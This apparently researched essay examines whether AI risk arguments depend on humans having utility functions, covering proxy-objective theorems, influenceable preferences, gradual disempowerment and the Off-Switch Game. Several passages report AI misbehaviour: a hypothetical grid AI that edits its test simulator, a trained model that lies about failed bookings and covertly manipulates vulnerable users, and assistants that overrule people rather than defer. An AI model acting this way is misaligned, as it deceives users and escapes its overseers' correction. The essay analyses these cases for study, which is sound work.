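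On this view, the lack of a single human utility function makes alignment easier, because designers can aim for any goal within an acceptable range. The risk remains because an AI could still end up with goals outside that range.

Grace also doubts that training would produce the kind of error that Yudkowsky's essay describes. AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave the nose off a human face, even though faces could be called fragile, since one without a nose looks badly wrong. Children do leave out the nose when they draw from memory, and Grace thinks that leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, which someone might make when writing down human values from memory. She accepts that an AI that only pretended to share our values could be arbitrarily far from them.

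Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals could produce a nearly worthless future if it pursued them hard enough. But he thinks developers can aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seek power. Such a system has to recognise which actions to reject. He compares this to recognising a photo of a cat, which image classifiers do well even though they represent cats differently from the way we do. Errors in that representation would matter much more if it were used to create the most cat-like image possible. The value-fragility argument is therefore strongest for an AI that maximises some quantity, which is the kind of AI that the mathematical models describe.

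### Two attributes out of four

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a designer gives a robot an objective that omits something she cares about. It describes the world with L numbers, called attributes, one for each thing she cares about. Her utility function U depends on all of them and rises whenever any one of them does. The robot's proxy objective depends on fewer than L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to get the highest proxy score it can. Each attribute has a minimum, and resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually means lowering others.

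Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of people's engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). They value the sum of the four, but they put only A and B in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The limit on resources is

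A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The designers benefit when the system starts work, but it later reduces diversity and well-being so much that they end up worse off than before it started.

According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. Suppose the proxy includes revenue but not diversity, and the robot settled on a state where diversity was above its minimum. It could increase its proxy score by reducing diversity slightly and using the freed resources to raise revenue, so it wouldn't have settled there.

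The proof relies on the limit on resources and on a proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, and it doesn't use U. So diversity and well-being would fall just as far if the designers had circular preferences or changed their minds every week.

But the theorem doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state might be the best one possible, as it would be for someone who cared only about A and B. We can call it bad only if we know something about what people want.

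### Many weightings instead of one

We don't have to know very much. The following argument adapts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example so that it doesn't need a single utility function U, though they don't make this argument themselves.

Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that all four start at 5, which uses up the resources because 4 × 5² = 100. A system that maximises A + B will raise both to √50, or about 7.07, and let C and D fall to 0. Now let each person have her own weights for the four attributes, written w<sub>A</sub>, w<sub>B</sub>, w<sub>C</sub> and w<sub>D</sub>. The change is worth

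2.07 × (w<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>) − 5 × (w<sub>C</sub> + w<sub>D</sub>)

to her, so she loses whenever

w<sub>C</sub> + w<sub>D</sub> > 0.414 × (w<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>)

| Person | Weights on A, B, C, D | Value at the start | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana in January | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Ana in March | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 15 | 14.1 |
| Ben | 1, 3, 0, 2 | 30 | 28.3 |
| An advertising executive | 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 25 | 28.3 |

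Ana's weights change between January and March, and Ben doesn't care about diversity at all, but the system makes both of them worse off by any of these weights. An observer could predict this without knowing the exact weights, as long as she knew that they all fell on the same side of the line. The executive, whose weights fall on the other side, gains from the system.

Incomplete preferences don't make much difference either. If Ana can't decide between several weightings, but C and D matter enough under all of them, she still prefers the starting state. Someone with circular preferences may have no weights at all, so we would have to ask her directly whether she prefers the starting state or the final one. That comparison doesn't require a full ranking of every possible state.

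With these weights, each extra unit of an attribute counts the same. If people care less about extra units the more they already have, the line usually moves so that more people lose. For instance, if the value of each attribute grows with its square root, the 0.414 falls to 0.19.

The same example supports Grace's point about small errors. Suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives too little weight to C and D. The last column shows the result for someone who cares about all four equally.

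| Weight on C and D in the proxy (A and B have 1) | Final A and B | Final C and D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.73 | 19.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 18.97 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |

A 10% error loses her almost nothing, while leaving out C and D loses her more than a quarter of the total. The 10% error does so little harm partly because of the squares, which mean that raising an attribute that is already high requires larger cuts to the others. If the four attributes only had to add up to 20 or less, the same error would lead the system to put everything into A and B and leave C and D at zero. That would be terrible for anyone who needs at least some of each. So Grace may be right about some environments and wrong about others, even if people's values are the same in both.

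### When losses have no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 is a stronger claim, and it does use the person's utility function U. Under certain conditions, for any utility level u, however low, a robot with an incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility to u or below.

One condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u to the person is compact. Here this means that the set includes its own boundary and that no attribute can rise or fall forever without leaving the set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say, roughly, that if you change the world too much in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. The other condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

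The proof starts with all the possible states worth at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. If an omitted attribute isn't already at its minimum in that state, the robot can lower it a little and raise one that the proxy includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that keeps increasing its proxy score will eventually pass this point.

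In the chemical plant example, the first condition would fail if the neighbours were always willing to accept a slightly dirtier river for another tonne of chemicals, however dirty the river already was. The plant could then keep polluting without ever making them worse off. The condition usually holds when people care less about extra chemicals the more they have, or when each extra tonne does more damage to the river than the last.

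The content example can't show unlimited losses. Resource use depends on the square of diversity, so negative values also use up resources, and the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero.

Theorem 2 also works with many utility functions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state it for one. We can apply it to each function separately, setting u slightly below the value that function gives the starting state, so we don't have to compare different people's scales. The theorem then gives a bound for each function, and if the river can get dirtier than that bound, the outcome is worse than the start according to that function. If there are finitely many functions, even a thousand for each person alive to cover their different moods, the lowest bound works for all of them.

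With infinitely many functions, there may be no lowest bound. Suppose the first function gives the river a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The river might have to be dirtier for the outcome to be bad according to each successive function, so no level of pollution would be bad according to them all. We could find a single bound that worked for every function if, for instance, the functions differed only in how much weight they gave the river and none gave it less than some fixed amount.

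Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid these losses. The designer could stop the robot from changing any omitted attribute, or keep updating the proxy as the world changes. The guarantees for these remedies depend on U more than Theorem 1 does. The designer must value changes in the included attributes correctly, and for one of the remedies she must know which attributes matter most to her at each moment. She must also remain able to change the proxy, which a power-seeking AI might prevent.

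### Not enough information

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much a designer would have to tell an AI to make it safe. In the paper's model, a true reward function r* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, according to the designer's preferences. The AI doesn't know r*, but has a fixed proxy based on what the designer managed to communicate, perhaps through ratings of its answers. It then learns how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

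One hypothetical example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its designer gives it a proxy goal that rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading gets too high, so the AI raises the limits. This reduces outages but risks a catastrophic blackout. The AI also edits the simulator so that the software keeps passing the tests. The designer could forbid these tricks once she knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

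Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained neural network for a brain will fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal will effectively rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They set a safety threshold somewhere between the average results of the two and call performance below it catastrophic, so catastrophes in their model come from competence.

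The paper's simplest case shows why safety takes so much information. Each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe. Suppose also that the outcomes are divided into a million equal groups, and the AI will be able to reach only one group, but the designer doesn't know which. The AI will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. To have a 50% chance of a safe result, the designer needs a proxy that ranks a safe outcome highest in half of the groups.

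More generally, if a is the chance that an outcome is attainable, p is the chance that it is safe, and v is the chance of safety that the designer wants, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × [v log<sub>2</sub>(v/p) + (1 − v) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − v)/(1 − p))]

bits of information about r*. In this example, the part in square brackets is about 4, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits.

That is only half a megabyte, and developers train language models on far more human feedback and writing than this. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure would be impossibly large, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to specify millions or billions in case most turned out to be unattainable. But identifying a safe outcome can take much less information than specifying a particular one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes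 about ten bits. So the requirement is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or hard to attain. The theorem doesn't prove that value is fragile, because it gives an enormous number only if we first assume something similar.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an AI that learns one flood is terrible can infer nothing about an almost identical flood. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups that share the same reward. They argue that grouping outcomes doesn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. That is plausible for small groups, but a group as broad as "the grid keeps working" contains very different outcomes, and a capable AI could almost certainly reach at least one of them. If people care about broad categories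 like that, the theorem no longer implies that the AI needs much information.

Less capable AI can be useful even with a poor proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy with very little information will improve on doing nothing if the AI doesn't optimise it too hard. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The recommendation system had a similar effect, judged by Ana's values in March. She valued the starting state at 15, and would value the result at 15.8 if the system stopped when A and B were at 6.32 and C and D at 3.16, but at 14.1 if it carried on to the end.

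These results depend on the AI lacking information about r*. Even if the designer had consistent, unchanging preferences, the AI would still cause a catastrophe if the proxy contained too little information about them. If the proxy were r* itself, the problem would disappear. So the objection that nobody can know a person's utility function, perhaps because behaviour alone doesn't reveal it, supports a premise of this argument.

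### Without a true reward

Marklund and colleagues assume that r* exists. Someone who denies that people have utility functions can object that there is no r* for the AI to be ignorant of, but part of the paper's argument holds even without a full utility function.

In the simplest case, r* only sorts outcomes into safe and unsafe. Its expected value is the probability of a safe outcome, which makes sense even if people don't satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms or rank the safe outcomes. For example, Ana could be unable to choose between careers in law and music, and both could count as safe.

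Or there could be many candidates for r*, such as one for each person, or one for each way of settling the comparisons that Ana can't make. A message of a million bits can't contain more than a million bits about any of them. If each candidate meets the theorem's assumptions and requires 4 million bits, the AI will on average fall below the safety threshold according to every one, so the lack of a single right answer doesn't help the designer. However, these are separate averages, so they don't show that any particular outcome would be catastrophic according to all the candidates at once.

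The argument fails for outcomes that nobody can sort into safe and unsafe. If Ana would call a future safe on Monday and unsafe on Tuesday, or if people could never agree about it, a proxy can't contain information about whether it is safe. Most people would quickly classify human extinction as unsafe. They might find it harder to classify a future in which an AI keeps some happy humans in a small habitat and uses the rest of the universe for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares call that a tragedy on a cosmic scale, but some of the people in the habitat might disagree.

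## Judging outcomes when preferences conflict or change

Every argument for catastrophic risk assumes that some outcome is bad, and people might disagree about whether it is. They might also judge the same outcome differently before and after it happens, especially if an AI has changed what they want.

Carlsmith makes this judgement in his last premise, that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He gives the premise a probability of 95% but admits that he hasn't thought about it very much. His estimate for the whole argument comes from multiplying six probabilities, of which this is the last:

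0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Someone who gave the last premise a 50% probability would still estimate the risk at 2.7%. To make the risk negligible by doubting that premise alone, she would have to be nearly certain that losing control to AI would be fine.

### Outcomes people agree and disagree about

Almost everyone, including people whose preferences among bets or careers are inconsistent, would rank human extinction below an ordinary future. People disagree more about disempowerment, because humans might survive it and whatever took over might have a good life of its own.

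Carlsmith considers a few reasons for optimism about a future without humans in charge. One is that all sufficiently intelligent systems might converge on the same goals because those goals are right. He finds this unconvincing, since an AI designed to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it got smarter. He objects less to the idea that such a future could be valuable because the AI systems might be conscious and happy, or might get what they want. Hanson's view that differing from today's values isn't bad in itself also supports this optimism.

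Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right if people knowingly choose it, which is why his premise includes the word "unintended". Someone who would welcome AI successors can still object if they take over by force.

Disagreement about values can also be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* describes a utilitarian and a Christian who work together to reduce poverty. If AI gave either of them far more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss. So an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could still cause a catastrophe by most other people's standards.

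A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian treat their neighbours alike but want very different universes. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom AI Impacts quotes, thinks this happens because people developed their moral systems to fit the same familiar cases. AI Impacts also quotes Carlsmith's comparison of classical utilitarians with negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering. With enough power, the first group would aim for bliss and the second for nothing at all, which means a few people would support extinction.

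This argument doesn't require humanity to have a utility function. Suppose there are 100 equally large groups, each with an ideal future that the other 99 consider worthless. Whichever group gets control, 99% of people will call the result a catastrophe. The groups could also agree in advance that they don't want any group to have that much power.

Real disagreements may be milder. People might tolerate each other's ideals if everyone got a decent share of the resources, and AI Impacts notes that they might largely agree after enough reflection. But sharing gets harder when resources run short. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes can satisfy both until there isn't enough energy to both paint and cut.

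In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) add that people have managed to live with inconsistent values partly because human institutions move slowly, which leaves time to correct mistakes. They think very capable AI would take away that time by speeding everything up, even if it had no hostile goals.

People already disagree about much smaller questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI system should behave. Truthfulness, at 49%, was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. The low figures for other values are weak evidence of disagreement, because the answers averaged 40 words and people may want things they didn't think to mention. But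 there was real conflict over guardrails and a human-like manner, which some respondents asked for while others asked for the opposite. Even so, people on both sides of the guardrails argument could object to a system that nobody can switch off.

### A feed that changes its reader

People's preferences change even without AI, and choosing to become a parent may change them a great deal. AI adds the possibility that a system changes someone's preferences and scores better as a result.

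Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In the usual model of an AI making a series of decisions, the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgement. The AI's action can now change both the world and the person, with probabilities

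T(s<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

and each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can get different scores from the same person at different times. If no way of behaving is best according to every θ she could reach, they call the situation "normatively ambiguous". The model then can't tell the AI what to do until somebody decides which θ counts.

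Suppose Ana likes long articles, and an AI can either leave her alone or show her a feed of short, angry videos that would gradually make her prefer such videos. Judged by her present tastes, her life would be worth 6 without the feed and 2 with it. Judged by her new tastes, those values would be 3 and 9.

| What the AI does | Value by Ana's present tastes | Value by the tastes the feed would give her |
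|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 6 | 3 |
| Shows her the feed | 2 | 9 |

If the AI judges outcomes by her initial tastes, leaving her alone scores 6 and showing her the feed scores 2, so it leaves her alone. If it judges each outcome by the tastes she ends up with, the feed scores 9 and leaving her alone scores 6, since her tastes then stay the same, so it shows her the feed. If it acts only when the action is better by both sets of tastes, it leaves her alone, because the feed is worse by her initial tastes.

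An AI that aims to satisfy the preferences people end up with has a reason to make those preferences easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant finds that she will end up happier if it soothes her worries about her health and supports her unhealthy eating. She really is satisfied in the end, but the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified.

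Comparing 9 with 6 is also suspect because the numbers come from different scales. A utility function's unit is arbitrary, so we could halve all the numbers in the last column and they would represent Ana's new tastes equally well. The feed would then be worth 4.5, and the AI would leave her alone. Designers usually choose a common scale without noticing, by counting clicks or ratings as if they meant the same thing before and after the change.

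Serving Ana's initial tastes seems less appealing if she drinks heavily and the AI offers her a course of therapy instead of a feed. She values life after therapy at 2 now but would value it at 9 afterwards. The numbers in the table are the same, yet most people would want the AI to offer the therapy. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are good.

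An AI that serves people's initial tastes can also keep those tastes from changing. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob is already one when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to revive his interest if it fades.

An AI might push people away from the tastes it is serving. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate being a poet once he becomes one. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him writing poetry.

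Acting only when an action beats doing nothing by every set of tastes a person could reach avoids these harms, but it rules out the therapy and can also rule out harmless improvements. Suppose the AI could recommend better long articles, which would be worth 7 by Ana's present tastes and 2 by the tastes the feed would give her. Leaving her alone would be worth 3 by those new tastes, so the rule forbids the recommendation even though she may never acquire them. Kanwal and Tran think this rule would often lead to doing nothing in real situations.

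Carroll and colleagues say that recommendation systems that learn by trial and error come closest to scoring each moment by the person's tastes at that moment. Suppose the scores for Ana are weekly and her tastes take a week to change. Over n weeks, the feed earns

2 + 9 × (n − 1)

and leaving her alone earns 6 × n. After two weeks the totals are 11 and 12, so an AI that plans two weeks ahead leaves her alone. After three weeks they are 20 and 18, so one that plans three weeks ahead shows her the feed. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the person has two possible reward functions and can't change back. If the change raises the average score in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause it.

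Making the AI plan less far ahead isn't a reliable solution. Clickbait gets a site attention immediately but damages users' trust later, so a short-sighted system will use it even when a far-sighted one might not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. One judges by the tastes the person would have developed without the AI, and another picks a single reward function as correct, as they think CEV does. Each rule either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Carroll and colleagues remain somewhat optimistic, because people help friends and children in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

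### What AI systems learn from approval

Whether a real system would behave like Ana's feed depends partly on what its training rewards. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that already had safety training and trained it to win approval from users simulated by other language models. They used about 128,000 opening prompts, covering therapy-like conversations, booking tickets, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

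The model learned to manipulate and deceive users within a few rounds of training. When its booking tool failed, it told users it had booked their tickets. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, which made them much more likely to try it.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This made the problem hard to detect, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

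Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped and stopped the booking assistant from lying. But the assistant then learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

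These results show that a model can learn to manipulate users when manipulation is rewarded. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward it, so the results don't show how often real people would. Most of the behaviour also won approval by appealing to preferences users already had. The advice about risky behaviour comes closer to changing what somebody wants.

Evidence from real users suggests that the incentive exists outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that risked distorting the user's view of reality, producing value judgements that weren't really the user's own, or leading the user to act against their values. Such conversations became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations where the risk was greater. The study measured the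 risk of harm, not harm itself, but a developer who trained a model on those ratings could end up rewarding the riskier conversations.

Experiments have also found changes in people's preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even if they hadn't chosen the AI at first. They made the second choice straight after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks and found that talking to a flattering AI made dealing with humans seem harder and less rewarding. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its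 users over 20 daily sessions, and found that the effects depended on both the strength and the length of exposure.

This is good evidence that AI can change whom people prefer to talk to, but it is much less certain whether AI could change their views on who should run the world.

### Limiting the influence

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably shape people's preferences, so designers should treat alignment as the problem of governing that influence. Like Carroll and colleagues, they include the person's preferences in what the AI can affect, but they divide those preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of someone's well-being only if it met five conditions:

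- Inner coherence: it doesn't create too much conflict between the layers, for example by encouraging a parent to earn more for a family she then never sees.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, the person doesn't strongly wish things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: it doesn't change her preferences too much or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it doesn't worsen the factual mistakes behind her preferences.
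- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Ana from the feed, because by the end she would give it 9. Bounded influence might. Let Δ<sub>t</sub> be the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under some baseline, such as life without it. The condition is

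Σ<sub>t</sub> Δ<sub>t</sub> ≤ B, and Δ<sub>t</sub> ≤ δ at every t

where B is a budget for total influence and δ is a limit at each moment. Suppose we measure Ana's taste for angry videos from 0 to 1, and it would stay at 0.2 without the feed. The feed raises it to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 over three weeks, so the gaps add up to 0.6. If B is 0.5, the AI can't show her the feed.

Under this version of the condition, an AI that gave Ana a lasting interest in gardening, moving her preferences by 0.1, would exceed the same budget in the sixth week, even though her preferences had not changed since the first. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast her preferences change, but it limits how far they are from the baseline, so it would allow a sudden jump within that distance.

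Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor's influence with a human tutor's, and they warn against using no intervention as the baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They acknowledge somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements. Their model also assumes that each person has a true level of well-being, which the AI can only estimate. Designers would still have to choose between Ana's old and new tastes, and to make that choice openly.

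### Losing control without a takeover

An AI could meet all these conditions with each person and still contribute to a change that leaves people with little influence over society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its instructions.

"Gradual Disempowerment" begins by claiming that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages and then much of their power as customers.

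Governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose taxes and labour they no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. In culture, ideas that badly harmed their followers have usually died out along with the communities that held them. If AI systems can spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms.

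Businesses and countries that refused to use AI would fall behind those that used it, so they might hand over control even if they would all prefer to keep it. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that didn't need them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like this assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while employers and armies still needed people, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

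Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require humans to have utility functions. They define alignment as how well a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and they don't claim that today's institutions satisfy those wants perfectly. A customer with circular preferences still gives a café a reason to sell her coffee, but she loses that influence if she has no money.

Calling the result a catastrophe takes more argument. In the extreme version, people can't afford food or energy because AI systems use the resources more profitably, which is bad by almost anyone's standards. In the milder version, people may live at least as well as they do now but control a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call that an enormous loss of human potential, but someone who values comfort and doesn't care about control might not mind.

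She might mind even less if AI systems had produced most of the films, news and conversation she grew up with. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that culture shapes what people want, and that many earlier societies would have found the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. They argue that we can still study how a culture affects human welfare. That is reasonable for hunger and disease, but it is less clear how to measure the welfare of contented people who have no say in their future.

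### Contented people in 2100

Suppose that in 2100 AI systems run everything, and people are content with this because the systems have shaped their tastes. On one view, unstable preferences weaken the case for calling this a catastrophe. Our values would have appalled many of our ancestors, and few of us think this makes our lives a disaster. If humans have no fixed standard, it is hard to say why the preferences of 2026 should take precedence over those of 2100.

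The other reading is that unstable preferences create an additional danger. An AI can satisfy Ana by making her like whatever is easiest to provide, much as Muehlhauser and Helm's machine might rewire people to want to lie on the ground. A critic who thinks people construct their preferences in response to each question should worry especially about a system that talks to those people every day.

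Which reading is stronger depends on the outcome. Extinction leaves nobody whose new preferences could favor it, and people would need very unusual preferences to welcome starvation. When a recommendation system neglects two of the four things people care about, the result can still be worse under many different weightings of the four. In cases like these, changing preferences do little to weaken the measure of harm.

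The first reading is persuasive in the case of the contented people of 2100. Their satisfaction counts for something, and it would be arrogant to call their lives worthless because they don't share our tastes. But we can't tell from their satisfaction whether the change was good, because the AI systems would have produced the same satisfaction whether they had taught people something true or worn down their resistance.

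Carlsmith answers that people should choose such a future knowingly. This helps, though an AI that can change what people want may also be able to change what they choose. We would need to tell persuasion from manipulation, as we do when we trust a teacher who changes a student's mind but object to a con artist who does the same. A good start is to ask whether Ana would have agreed to the feed if she had known what it would do to her. That test would rule out the angry videos, but it might also rule out the therapy if she still wanted to drink.

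## Which alignment methods depend on human utility functions

Some of the best-known plans for making AI safe depend on people having utility functions, or at least reward functions that a machine can learn. If people have neither, those plans may fail, but AI would be no less dangerous. Someone can believe that the chemical plant's system might lock its owners out and that a leading plan for preventing this relies on a false assumption about the owners.

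### An assistant that isn't sure what Ana wants

Stuart Russell thinks the usual way of building AI, which is to give a system a fixed objective, is a mistake because the system will pursue that objective even if its designers left something out. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

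Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model in 2016. Researchers call it an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and both earn the reward

r(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a<sub>H</sub> is what the person does, a<sub>R</sub> is what the robot does, and θ stands for everything the person cares about. She knows θ and the robot doesn't. The robot isn't supposed to copy her tastes. If it sees Ana make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her, not to drink it.

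This model assumes that a human reward function exists and is stable, because θ exists before the game begins and stays the same until it ends. The model's main attraction is that the robot doesn't need to know the function at the start. But the robot has to learn about θ from Ana's behaviour, and since her behaviour alone fits any reward function, its designers must also assume something about how her choices reflect what she wants. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, Russell counts changing preferences and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour among the problems his approach has to solve.

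### When it pays to ask

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small assistance game, the Off-Switch Game, to argue that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off. Suppose Ana's assistant is thinking of booking her a hotel and can't cancel the booking later. It believes there is a 60% chance that the hotel is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Doing nothing is worth 0. Booking at once is worth

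0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8

The assistant can also propose the hotel and let Ana decide. If she always approves hotels that are good for her and rejects the others, deferring to her is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

so the assistant should ask. Here her "no" plays the part of the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a person who never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either way.

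Now suppose that Ana errs with probability e, whether the hotel is good or bad. She then approves a good hotel with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−8) = 6 − 9.2e

This is greater than 2.8 only when e is below 3.2/9.2, or about 0.35. If the assistant thinks Ana gets such questions wrong more often than that, it expects a better result for her if it books without asking.

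The limit falls quickly as the assistant becomes more confident that the hotel is good.

| Chance that the hotel is good | Value of booking at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

The disease problem suggests how high error rates can get. At least half of the students would have answered differently if they had read the other wording. If each student preferred one of the two programmes regardless of the wording, then at least a quarter of their answers were wrong, averaged over the two wordings. A machine that expected this error rate would still ask about the hotel if it were 60% sure, but not if it were 80% sure.

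Some of the students may have had no such preference. In that case their answers can't be wrong, and e has no meaning until the designers decide what the students "really" want. So human inconsistency is a problem for this plan, but it offers little reassurance, because it gives the machine a reason to overrule people.

### A machine that trusts its own guess

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, builds his objection on an example of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob is considering a hotel for Alice. In one version, Rob thinks the hotel's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. There is a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel, and if she does, it is worth 45 to her on average, so deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but he gains very little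 by it. With an error rate of e, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 + 0.1 × e × (−5) = 40.5 − 41e

and an error rate above about 1.2% is enough to make Rob book without asking.

Such errors could easily happen. Rob might mishear, or Alice might lie, deceive herself or say no as a bargaining tactic. Designers could try to build an AI that never considers these possibilities, but Neth doubts that anyone would want to use it. A machine that believed people always say what they really want would be very bad at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray each other, and at much ordinary work.

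Perhaps Rob is right not to ask. If Alice often errs and he has good reason to think she would like the hotel, overruling her benefits her. Neth accepts this when Rob starts with sensible beliefs about Alice. But Russell's plan was attractive because the machine would defer to people without designers having to write down the correct reward function. If deference depends on the machine's starting beliefs about human preferences, designers have to get those right, which is presumably just as hard. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine might go ahead with it without checking if it were confident enough that people would approve.

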